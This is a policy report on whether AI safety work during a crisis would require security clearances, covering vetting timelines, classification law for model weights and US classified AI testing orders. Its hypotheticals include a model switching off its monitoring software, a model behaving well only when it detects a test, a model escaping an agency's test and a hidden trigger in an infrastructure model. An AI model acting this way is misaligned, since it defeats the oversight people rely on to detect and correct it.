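# Would AI safety work in a crisis require access to classified information?

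## The question, and how security clearances work

A security clearance is the US government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Classified information is anything the government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under an executive order, and Restricted Data, which is information on nuclear weapons and materials that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. Over four million people hold clearances, according to testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Getting a new clearance usually takes months.

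AI safety work includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, finding out why a model misbehaves, and making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Most of the people who do this work are at companies, universities and nonprofits. They might all be in demand at once during a crisis period, meaning the months around the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe. Surge staffing means bringing many extra qualified people into urgent work within weeks or a few months. How much the clearance system would hinder surge staffing depends on how much of the work involves classified information.

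### A researcher who has to start on Monday

In a hypothetical crisis, a company's most capable model has begun switching off the software that monitors it, and nobody knows why. On a Thursday, a federal agency calls an interpretability researcher at a university, who studies the internal computations of trained models to work out why they behave as they do. The agency wants her at work on Monday, but she has never held a clearance.

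Suppose everything she needs belongs to the company: the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), the logs of its actions, and the engineers' notes. Being sensitive does not by itself make any of this classified. She can sign a nondisclosure agreement, perhaps go through the company's own background check, and start work.

Suppose an intelligence agency also holds a Secret report suggesting that a foreign government tampered with the model's training data. Under ordinary procedure, she will not be able to read that report on Monday, or for months afterward. She may still be able to do her work, because a colleague with a clearance might read the report and, if the agency agrees, tell her which part of the model to look at. But the report might be the whole reason for the call, and her analysis might be close to useless without it.

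### The argument in four premises

LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, makes a detailed case that clearances would hold up people like her. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the government could bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis, and lists clearances among the main barriers. Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Much urgent safety work needs classified information.
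2. Most people able to do that work hold no clearance.
3. A clearance takes longer than the crisis allows.
4. No workaround is good enough.

If all four are true, clearance delays hold up the surge. LawAI would accept the fourth only as a description of current arrangements, because it wants the government to clear experts before a crisis.

Premise 2 is probably right, though LawAI offers no count. It interviewed practitioners in government, industry, academia and nonprofits and concluded that most of the relevant expertise sits outside government. People outside government can still hold clearances, and MITRE and RAND, two of the outside organizations LawAI names, do a good deal of classified work. But most safety researchers at AI companies and universities probably don't have a clearance.

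Premise 1 is the least examined, and the rest matters little if it is false. If none of the researcher's work involves classified information, it doesn't matter whether her clearance takes a week or a year. LawAI writes in its summary that crisis response "will often require clearances". In the body of the report, it makes the weaker claim that experts "may need" Secret or Top Secret access, which it infers from the crises it imagines. It considers clearing them prudent even if they turn out not to need any particular secret, because nobody can predict the details. That is a sensible rule for planning, but it is weak evidence about how much of the work is classified.

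Three of the seven imagined crises start from government secrets: a commercial model that pieces together classified facts about spy satellites, a classified Defense Department warning system that issues alerts on bad data, and an espionage agent that escapes from an intelligence agency's test. The other four start in the private sector. A compromised model guards critical infrastructure, hackers steal a company's weights, an attacker gets past a model's safeguards to design a pathogen, and a drug company's AI agent designs a poison. Intelligence could matter in those cases too (in the theft, intelligence agencies notice people downloading the stolen weights). But much of the work LawAI assigns to the experts there, such as taking apart the infrastructure model to look for a hidden trigger, is on commercial software.

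Federal hiring is also slow. LawAI finds that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, so a researcher joining an agency's payroll might wait nearly as long even if the job required no clearance. When hiring and vetting happen at the same time, the clearance adds delay only if it takes longer than the hiring.

### Levels, compartments and need to know

Officials classify information at one of three levels, based on the damage to national security they could reasonably expect from its disclosure. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Whether a company's model weights or a researcher's findings could be classified at all is a separate legal question.

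Some classified material, mostly from intelligence sources, is kept in compartments with their own access controls. The government calls this material sensitive compartmented information, or SCI. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs a further review and approval to see it.

The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, grants two clearances of its own. A Q clearance corresponds roughly to Top Secret and covers Restricted Data up to that level. An L clearance corresponds roughly to Secret but covers Restricted Data only up to Confidential. The difference would matter to anyone judging whether an AI model gives real help with a bomb. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal security rule for contractors, classifies information on how the components of a nuclear weapon work as Secret or Top Secret Restricted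 Data, which an L does not cover.

A clearance does not entitle its holder to see everything at its level. Under the contractor rule, an authorized person must have a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning that an assigned task requires the information. In a surge, a newly cleared expert therefore still has to wait for someone to decide what information she needs. But a team leader can also often confine the secret part of a job to two or three people and let the rest of the team work without it.

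### From sponsor to decision

AI researchers cannot apply for security clearances on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for would-be contractors, explains. They therefore cannot get cleared as a precaution before an institution takes them on for a role that requires access to classified information.

Once she has a sponsor, the process has three phases. During initiation, she fills in a long questionnaire about her life and gives her fingerprints. Investigators then check records and interview her and her employers, colleagues, neighbors and friends. In the last phase, adjudication, an official weighs the findings and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work. It makes 85% of the government's clearance decisions, according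 to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

An application with missing fingerprints or the wrong level of investigation goes back to the sender. This happened to only 2.9% of cases in the spring of 2026, and each rejection takes 12.5 days on average to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. Past drug use is a larger worry. LawAI thinks the standards on it may disqualify or deter many candidates in places like Silicon Valley.

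Her employer may also need to be cleared. If an agency hires her directly, for example as a temporary employee, it can grant her access itself, a power the contractor rule expressly preserves. If she stays on the university's payroll and the university does the work under a classified contract or grant, the rule applies in full, since it covers educational institutions. The university's employees may not see classified information until the government has found the university eligible, which usually means issuing a facility clearance, according to eCFR. The rule also covers people who don't need the information, if the workplace cannot prevent them from seeing or overhearing it.

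Under its plan, DCSA aims to finish vetting an organization within 14 days in 90% of cases and within 30 days in the rest, but it may actually take much longer.

Keeping classified material on the premises requires a separate approval. Documents can go into an approved safe. Material too large or awkward for a safe needs what the rule calls a closed area, and compartmented intelligence needs a specially accredited room. This could be a serious obstacle for AI work in particular. An interpretability researcher has to run the model, often on a large cluster of chips, and the cluster would need protection too if the weights or the data were classified. Clearing the researcher quickly would not help much if she had nowhere to run her experiments.

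### Researchers who are not US citizens

A non-citizen ordinarily cannot hold a clearance. The exception is a limited access authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, this authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers one program or project, and ends when that program or project ends.

A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways allows these authorizations only in rare cases where the person has an unusual skill that the department urgently needs, and no citizen who holds or could get a clearance is available. The same restriction applies to permanent residents. The checklist also forbids interim access while an application is pending, so this route wouldn't provide access by Monday.

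LawAI notes that non-citizens make up a significant portion of the AI talent in the United States. Premise 3 understates the problem for them when the work involves Top Secret material, because they could not get access however long they waited.

### How long a clearance takes

Published figures for how long a clearance takes differ by months, largely because they cover different groups of people and are calculated differently. Some are averages of all cases, while others are averages of only the fastest 90%, which makes the process look quicker.

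DCSA presented the latest figures for defense contractors' staff, which cover every case, to an industry advisory committee in 2026, and ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported them. An initial Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average: 20 for initiation, 97 for investigation and 126 for adjudication, the decision on whether to grant it. An initial Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 59 for investigation and 117 for adjudication. At both levels, adjudication now takes longer than investigation.

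The times are shorter across the whole government. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the fastest 90% of cases in January to March 2026 took an average of 148 days in its High Risk tier, which includes Top Secret clearances, and 85 days in its Moderate Risk tier, which includes Secret ones. These times run from the start of the paperwork to the recorded decision. The Council projects 146 and 82 days for the following quarter, against targets of 75 and 40.

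The method of counting explains only part of the gap. For October to December 2025, both series used the fastest 90% of cases, so they are comparable. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reports 227 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) reports 205 and 92 days government-wide for the same quarter. Contractors' staff therefore waited about three weeks longer for Top Secret and about nine weeks longer for Secret. One cause, according to ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026), is the very large number of military recruits in the government-wide data. A university researcher who comes in through a contractor would probably wait closer to the contractor figures.

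| Who, and when | What the figure measures | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors' staff, latest 2026 figures | Average of all cases | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs |
| Defense contractors' staff, Oct–Dec 2025 | Average of fastest 90% | 156 | 227 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, Oct–Dec 2025 | Average of fastest 90% | 92 | 205 | Performance Accountability Council |
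| Whole government, Jan–Mar 2026 | Average of fastest 90%, by risk tier | 85 | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole government, Apr–June 2026 | Projection for fastest 90%, by risk tier | 82 | 146 | Performance Accountability Council |

All of these numbers may be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) warns of significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found that the Performance Accountability Council reported 104 days for Secret clearances in one report and 92 for the same quarter in the next, without mentioning the change. For April to June 2026, the Council's main report gives 67 days for the fastest 90% of High Risk investigations, but its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives 60.

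Processing times are falling, at least government-wide. The Top Secret figure was 206 days in early 2025. In June 2026, DCSA officials described AI tools that cut background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Some individual checks may now be that fast, but whole investigations take longer. High Risk investigations averaged 82 days that quarter across all cases.

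Premise 3 therefore holds for ordinary procedure. On any of these figures, a crisis lasting weeks would end before the typical new applicant got a final decision, and a four-month crisis would end before most Top Secret applicants got one. Compartmented access (SCI) takes even longer. Before the latest improvements, LawAI estimated that Top Secret clearance with SCI access took at least six months and often a year or more.

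Nobody has published how fast DCSA could clear a few hundred AI experts if it put them at the front of the line. It had about 121,000 investigations pending in the spring of 2026, so a few hundred more would barely change the total. Priority processing is available for a fee, but the interviews and record checks would still take time.

### Interim access and other ways around the wait

An interim clearance gives a person provisional access before the full investigation ends. She submits the paperwork, and officials grant the clearance if their first review turns up nothing worrying. Experts told LawAI that this can shorten the wait by several months, and that some agencies grant interim clearances much more readily than others.

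The Council tracks a broader category, the preliminary determination, a decision to let someone begin work based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few high-yield checks. From April to June 2026, these decisions took an average of 24 days for High Risk positions and 11 days for Moderate Risk ones. About 80% of people going through vetting can start work before the final decision.

These figures are weaker evidence against premise 4 than they appear, because they cover more than clearances. A jump in the latest count came partly from the Agriculture Department's lowest-tier checks, which have nothing to do with secrets. Permission to begin work does not always include permission to read classified material, and the Council does not report how many people received both together. Only about half of agencies sent in data the quarter before. The 24-day figure shows how quickly the government can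 complete a first check, but it is a poor guide to when the researcher could open the Secret report.

The White House has granted access faster when it wanted to. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim Top Secret and SCI access for incoming staff, for up to six months, so they could start work before their investigations were finished. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* describes this and cites a press report that one aide worked for more than a year without completing the normal process. She has since received a clearance. So a president who judged an AI emergency serious enough could grant access immediately and accept the risk. Whether a president would do so for several hundred outside scientists, many of whom hold stock in the companies under investigation, is less clear.

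The remaining workarounds depend on earlier preparation. Someone who already holds a clearance can move between jobs within the Defense Department in about two days, according to the Council's figures. Transfers between agencies can be slower, and LawAI heard of some that took weeks or months. LawAI also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a standing pool of experts whom the government would clear before any crisis. Neither option helps a researcher whom nobody sponsored in time. Of these routes, only interim access could open to her within weeks.

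## Whether model weights and research findings can be classified

Most US classification happens under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a private company's model weights and safety research ordinarily fall outside it, even if they could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons information is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 can make it secret no matter who produced it.

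The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees classification across the government, and in its *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), its director described the order as the source of the rules.

### The four conditions

To classify a piece of information for the first time, an official must satisfy four conditions in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009):

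1. The official has the authority to classify. The president, the vice president and certain agency heads have it, and they can delegate it in writing to other government officials.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
4. The official could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

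An advanced AI model would easily fit the listed categories, which include technological matters relating to national security, the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials could also describe the damage if, for example, a hostile government stole the weights of a model that is good at hacking. So most disputes about AI would be about whether the information has the required connection to the government. The order's definition of "information" includes the same connection, so this limit applies to all of its other rules too.

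"Control" is the vaguest part of that connection, and the order does not define it. The 1995 order it replaced defined control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, an agency does not gain control of a company's secrets just by holding a copy. A government lawyer could argue for a wider, everyday meaning, that whoever can decide who sees something controls it.

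Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the four conditions. The compiled facts must also be government information, so a model trained on billions of public documents, though it somewhat resembles a compilation, would still need a government connection to be classified.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This applies to only some AI research. The ban probably protects a theorem about why large neural networks generalize, but it would not stop officials from classifying a government-funded method for stripping the safeguards from a model that the military uses, because that method is clearly related to national security.

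### A company's own weights

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money and sells access to it. Officials cannot classify the weights under the order, however capable the model is, because the government did not produce or commission them and does not own them. Subscribing to the model does not change this. If an agency tests the model for dangerous abilities, it may classify its own questions and results, but the weights still belong to the company.

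The Defense Department's information security manual applies the same principle to contractors. If a contractor does independent research without access to related classified information, officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the contractor asks for them to be classified.

To classify commercial weights, the government would have to buy them, take over the company, or get Congress to pass a new law. Until it does, an interpretability researcher who has to start quickly needs only the company's agreement to study them.

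### A copy of the weights on a classified network

In May 2026 the Department of War, the newer name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 environments, which hold information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 environments, which hold what Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) calls highly restricted data. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details.

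This expansion was fast. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI company with products available in classified settings, and it supplied them through third parties, according to Reuters reporting in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. In late February, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the classified network after Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down over surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

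The department's announcement leaves open whether it treats its copies of the weights as classified. Copying a model onto a Secret network does not add secrets to it, because the weights are identical to those on the company's servers. In 2024, government nuclear specialists tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic was selling the same model to the public and continued to do so. If copying the weights there had made the weights themselves classified, every company engineer who could open the files would have needed a clearance.

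When a model runs on a classified network, its logs contain secrets because users type them into prompts and the model draws on secret documents to answer. Agencies ordinarily treat any storage device on such a network as classified at the network's level until someone has reviewed it, so an uncleared engineer can't simply log in and inspect the system.

If a commercial model misbehaved on a classified network, a researcher without a clearance could examine identical weights at the company, but she could not read the logs. If the fault appeared only in response to classified prompts, she might also be unable to reproduce it until a cleared colleague found an unclassified prompt that triggered it.

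There is little public guidance on these questions. In early 2024 the Pentagon's AI office was drafting a classification guide for large language models, and an interagency team was working on guidelines for the rest of the government, according to DefenseScoop (2024). One worry was that a model could combine harmless-looking details, such as those in maintenance manuals, and reveal more than the military wanted. In a notice on AI systems, ISOO (2026) advises agencies to have their technology and classification staff jointly assess each system before allowing classified information on it. This leaves much to each agency's judgment.

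### Weights trained on classified data

The answer changes if the model is trained on classified data. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on such data. Surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could then become embedded in the models, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained on the data in an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would still own the data.

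When a person restates classified information or generates it "in new form", the original classification carries over to the new material without anyone making a new decision to classify it. The order calls this derivative classification. A model that can recite parts of a secret report contains some of its content, so the weights would take on the report's classification.

The answer is less clear if the model has learned something general from the secret reports, such as how to format an assessment, and nobody can extract any of their content. Under the order's wording, those weights might not contain classified information at all. Everforth ECS, a government technology vendor, asserts that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. That opinion has no legal force, but officials would probably treat the model the same way, because nobody can currently prove that a large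 model has retained none of the secret content.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the whole department could give classified answers to people without the right clearance. The safest response would be to handle the model at the classification level of the most secret material it had learned from. Only cleared people could then investigate it, and some would also need access to the relevant compartments.

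Some training methods could shrink the problem because they leave the original weights untouched and store what the model has learned in a small separate file. That file would be classified, while the original model stayed open to uncleared researchers. The order already asks officials, where practicable, to do something similar with mostly unclassified documents by moving the classified part into an addendum. It is unknown whether agencies would accept this approach for models.

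### Weights trained under a government contract

If an agency pays a company to train a model for it, the company produces the weights for the government, even if the contract lets the company keep ownership. Officials could then classify the weights if disclosure would damage national security in some way they can describe. The contract alone doesn't make the weights classified, and the government buys plenty of unclassified software.

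The order is harder to apply to projects that mix government and commercial work. An agency might pay a company to adapt a general model to a military task, and the company might then add some of the improvements to the model it sells to everyone. Only the adaptation was produced for the government, and the order has no rule for separating it from the rest of the model when the changes are spread throughout the weights.

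Contractors and grantees who produce something they believe requires classification must protect it as classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. A month is a long time in a crisis, and until the agency decides, the contractor or grantee could not show the material to an uncleared colleague.

### An alignment finding made at a company

Suppose a company's safety team discovers that its model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise. Because the team used the company's own model and computers, the finding belongs to the company, and officials have no more power to classify it than to classify the weights.

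A company's finding doesn't become classified just because the company tells the government about it. An agency could classify its own analysis, such as a memo connecting the finding to intelligence about a foreign sabotage program, but the company would still have its original report and could keep discussing it with outside researchers. If the team had found the problem by using classified test questions, however, a write-up that revealed those questions would be classified.

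National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, gives university researchers some extra protection. Its policy is to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to classify it. Agencies may not add informal restrictions of their own, though existing statutes still apply.

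The directive therefore gives an agency a choice between classifying a university's federally funded research and leaving it unrestricted. It does little for the company's safety team, because its definition excludes proprietary research whose results a company would normally keep private.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" theory

The executive order leaves nuclear secrets to the Atomic Energy Act. The act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it requires no connection to the government.

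Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" theory. In the newspaper column *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government did not have to show that anyone had ever classified the information, or that it had leaked from the government. The government only had to show that the information met the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute requires.

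The Energy Department's own rules are more cautious. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) lets only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice that reveals no details. But under the same rules, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until an official decides, so someone who worked out a bomb design at home would not be sure of their legal position until then.

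### The Progressive case

The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and he maintained that all his sources were unclassified. In February, the magazine *The Progressive* sent his article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the article. The magazine refused. The government sued on March 8 and won a temporary restraining order the next day and a preliminary injunction on March 26.

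Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the information in the article was already public, but he concluded that it also contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in the public record. Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant facts and put them together. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, though he doubted it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial base. He recognized that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but a mistake in its favor could lead to nuclear annihilation.

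The secret came out despite the injunction. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government gave up the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

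The entry's description of Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent seems too strong. The opinion was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, the injunction did not survive, and no appeals court decided whether the born secret theory is constitutional. The case does show that the government can block a publication within a day of suing and keep it blocked for months.

### Whether a model can contain Restricted Data

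A capable enough model might produce weapon design information that nobody gave it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this output could be Restricted Data even if the model put it together entirely from public sources, much as Morland did. This reading of the act seems right. It is less clear whether the model's weights would also be Restricted Data, including when nobody is asking the model about bombs.

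The Energy Department's rules distinguish information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the "matter" that carries it, such as a document or a computer file. Classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information. If a user can get a working design by asking a model, the file containing the model's weights seems to reveal that design. Weights are arguably just another unreadable format, like an encrypted blueprint, which still contains the design. The rules also let officials classify a large collection of unclassified facts when their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value, which is roughly what training does.

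On the other side, being able to derive information is different from containing it. A good physicist might be able to design a bomb, but nobody considers her brain a classified document. A similar case arose in 1976, when John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his paper, according to Zhang and Henderson, but Phillips remained free. The department also presumes that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified. If a model has learned only those subjects and derives a design step by step when someone asks, it may contain nothing classified until it starts to answer.

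Whether the weights can be classified might depend on whether the model has memorized a design or can derive one. A court would struggle to tell which, and interpretability researchers sometimes can't tell either. Most models would probably do some of both.

Zhang and Henderson instead suggest that openly published weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear information from them, but that with a closed model only the outputs might be, because the developer can filter them. This distinction helps in judging whether a company has communicated Restricted Data, which is an offense under the act if the company intends to harm the United States or has reason to believe the communication will. It is less convincing as an account of what the weights contain, since a filter doesn't change them.

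Under the department's rules, anyone who generates matter that potentially contains Restricted Data and intends to release it to the public must get it reviewed first. Read literally, this rule could apply to a company about to publish the weights of a model that is good at nuclear physics. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and they note that smaller developers can't rely on the private conversations that large companies have with officials.

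If the weights of a leading commercial model were Restricted Data, the company's own engineers would need clearances to work with them, and so would every outside researcher in a crisis. Almost all safety work on that model would immediately involve classified information. That would be so disruptive that the government has a strong reason to avoid this reading and classify only the model's dangerous answers.

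### Secrecy that is not classification

Several other bodies of law restrict what people can do with AI models and research. None of them makes information classified, so none requires a security clearance.

| Type of control | When it applies | Who decides | What an outside researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | The information has a government connection and its disclosure would cause damage | An official with authority to classify | A clearance, a nondisclosure agreement and a need to know |
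| Restricted Data | The information concerns nuclear weapons or materials | The Energy Department | A clearance that covers Restricted Data, and a need to know |
| Patent secrecy order | Someone applies for a patent | The Patent Office, at an agency's request | Permission under the order |
| Export controls | Someone sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national | Usually the Commerce or State Department | Possibly a license, if she is a foreign national |
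| Trade secrecy | A company keeps valuable information to itself | The company | The company's agreement |

Patent secrecy orders come closest to classifying private ideas. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in creating it. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed. In a 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations examined these orders alongside cryptography research and Restricted Data. The orders matter little for AI safety work in a crisis because they apply only to patent applications, and companies don't usually try to patent their model weights or their explanations of why a model misbehaved.

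Export controls briefly covered model weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless those weights were published. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

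Other export rules still apply to technical data about weapons and to some technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security points out that frontier models can probably generate such data, so a foreign user might obtain it through a chat window without getting the weights. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which matters more for crisis staffing. A researcher who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident might therefore need a license even for unclassified work.

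Trade secrecy covers most of what companies hide. They protect their weights and unpublished research with contracts and access controls, and theft of a trade secret can be a federal crime. But a company can give an outsider access whenever it chooses.

### What courts have not decided

No court has ruled on whether the government can classify a private company's AI research or weights. If Congress passed a law allowing it, the first obstacle would be the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety to justify one. Mark and Scher support restricting dangerous AI and call research classification a sound policy, so they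 had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

Weights arguably have weaker protection as speech than algorithms do. The main precedent is a 1990s dispute over whether Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish an encryption program. The trial court treated his software as speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code written for a machine from code that communicates with people, but the case ended without a binding ruling. Weights look more like instructions for a machine, but interpretability researchers also read them, which makes the analogy less secure.

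The meaning of "control" in Executive Order 13526 is also unsettled. Courts ordinarily defer to agencies on whether information is properly classified, and FAS's *Court Says Agency Classification Decision is Not "Logical"* describes a ruling against the US Trade Representative as extraordinary for that reason. A company might have a better chance if it argued that the order doesn't cover its information, rather than disputing whether disclosure would cause damage. Judges are probably more willing to decide the order's scope than to second-guess a prediction of harm.

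A crisis could be over before any of these arguments reached an appeals court. Judge Warren concluded that he could have stopped The Progressive from publishing even without the Atomic Energy Act, because the harm would have been direct, immediate and irreparable. The government could make the same argument about a paper explaining how to disable a powerful model's safeguards. Such an injunction would prevent publication, but it would not by itself stop uncleared researchers from working on the problem inside the company. The lawsuit might still require some participants to have security clearances. When Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators who would report back in ten days, he noted that the mediators would have to be cleared.

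## US policy on classified AI testing, from the 2024 memorandum to the orders of 2026

Officials usually cannot classify a company's AI model, but they can classify their own tests of it. Presidents Biden and Trump have both ordered agencies to run classified tests since 2024. Biden's instructions covered hacking and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, while Trump's main order on testing covers only hacking. The published orders of both presidents leave unclassified alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and on detecting when they do not.

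### How NSM-25 divided the tests

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), signed on October 24, 2024, assigned unclassified AI tests to the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department. It assigned most classified tests to agencies that already handled the relevant secrets.

The institute had to lead voluntary testing of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, before companies released them. It had to test whether a model could help with hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate building other models with these abilities. Alignment researchers study models that act maliciously on their own, so the tests closest to their work were unclassified.

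The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive hacking.

The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA had to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also needed automated tests, a way for human experts to probe a model directly, and technical and legal tools for moving companies' models into its facilities quickly. It had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, testing the model as received and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its abilities.

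For chemical and biological weapons, the memorandum asked only for a plan and a pilot project. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for a weapons program. Checking whether a model's instructions for a pathogen would work can look a lot like developing the pathogen.

| Who | Task | Classified? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Develop rapid tests of hacking ability | Yes | February 21, 2025 (120 days) |
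| NNSA | Develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk | Both kinds | February 21, 2025 (120 days) |
| AI Safety Institute | Test at least two frontier models before release for cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | No | April 22, 2025 (180 days) |
| Energy Department | Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | At the appropriate level | April 22, 2025 (180 days) |
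| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for chemical and biological evaluations | Roadmap for classified tests | May 22, 2025 (210 days) |
| Energy Department | Start a pilot project with facilities for chemical and biological tests | Yes | July 21, 2025 (270 days) |

Both the classified and the unclassified tests cover hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Biden called the classified tests "complementary" to the unclassified ones, so an expert without a clearance could do a good deal of work even on these subjects. For example, she could measure how well a model finds flaws in ordinary software, while a cleared NSA team tested it against techniques the agency keeps secret.

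The two sides still had to exchange results. Agencies that tested a model had to send their findings to the institute within 30 days, subject to the usual protections for classified information. The institute was also the main channel for warning a developer that its model could seriously harm the public. If a warning rested on a classified test, some institute staff would have needed clearances to read the result, and the company would have needed either a cleared employee or a version with the classified details removed.

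### What NSM-25 said about talent and clearances

NSM-25 required the State, Defense, Justice, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies to revise their hiring policies. These agencies had to use all available authorities to address the shortage of AI talent, "including expedited security clearance procedures as appropriate". They also had to identify "security hurdles" to hiring and ways to overcome them.

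This instruction was weak. It created no new procedure and set no deadline, since agencies could make the changes during their regular policy reviews. It was meant to help agencies adopt AI and made no provision for an emergency. The Commerce Department was not on the list, even though the department included the AI Safety Institute.

The memorandum also called it a national security priority to let highly skilled non-citizens enter and work in the United States. The instructions that followed, on visas and immigration, could have brought more foreign AI researchers into the country, but a visa would not have given them access to classified information.

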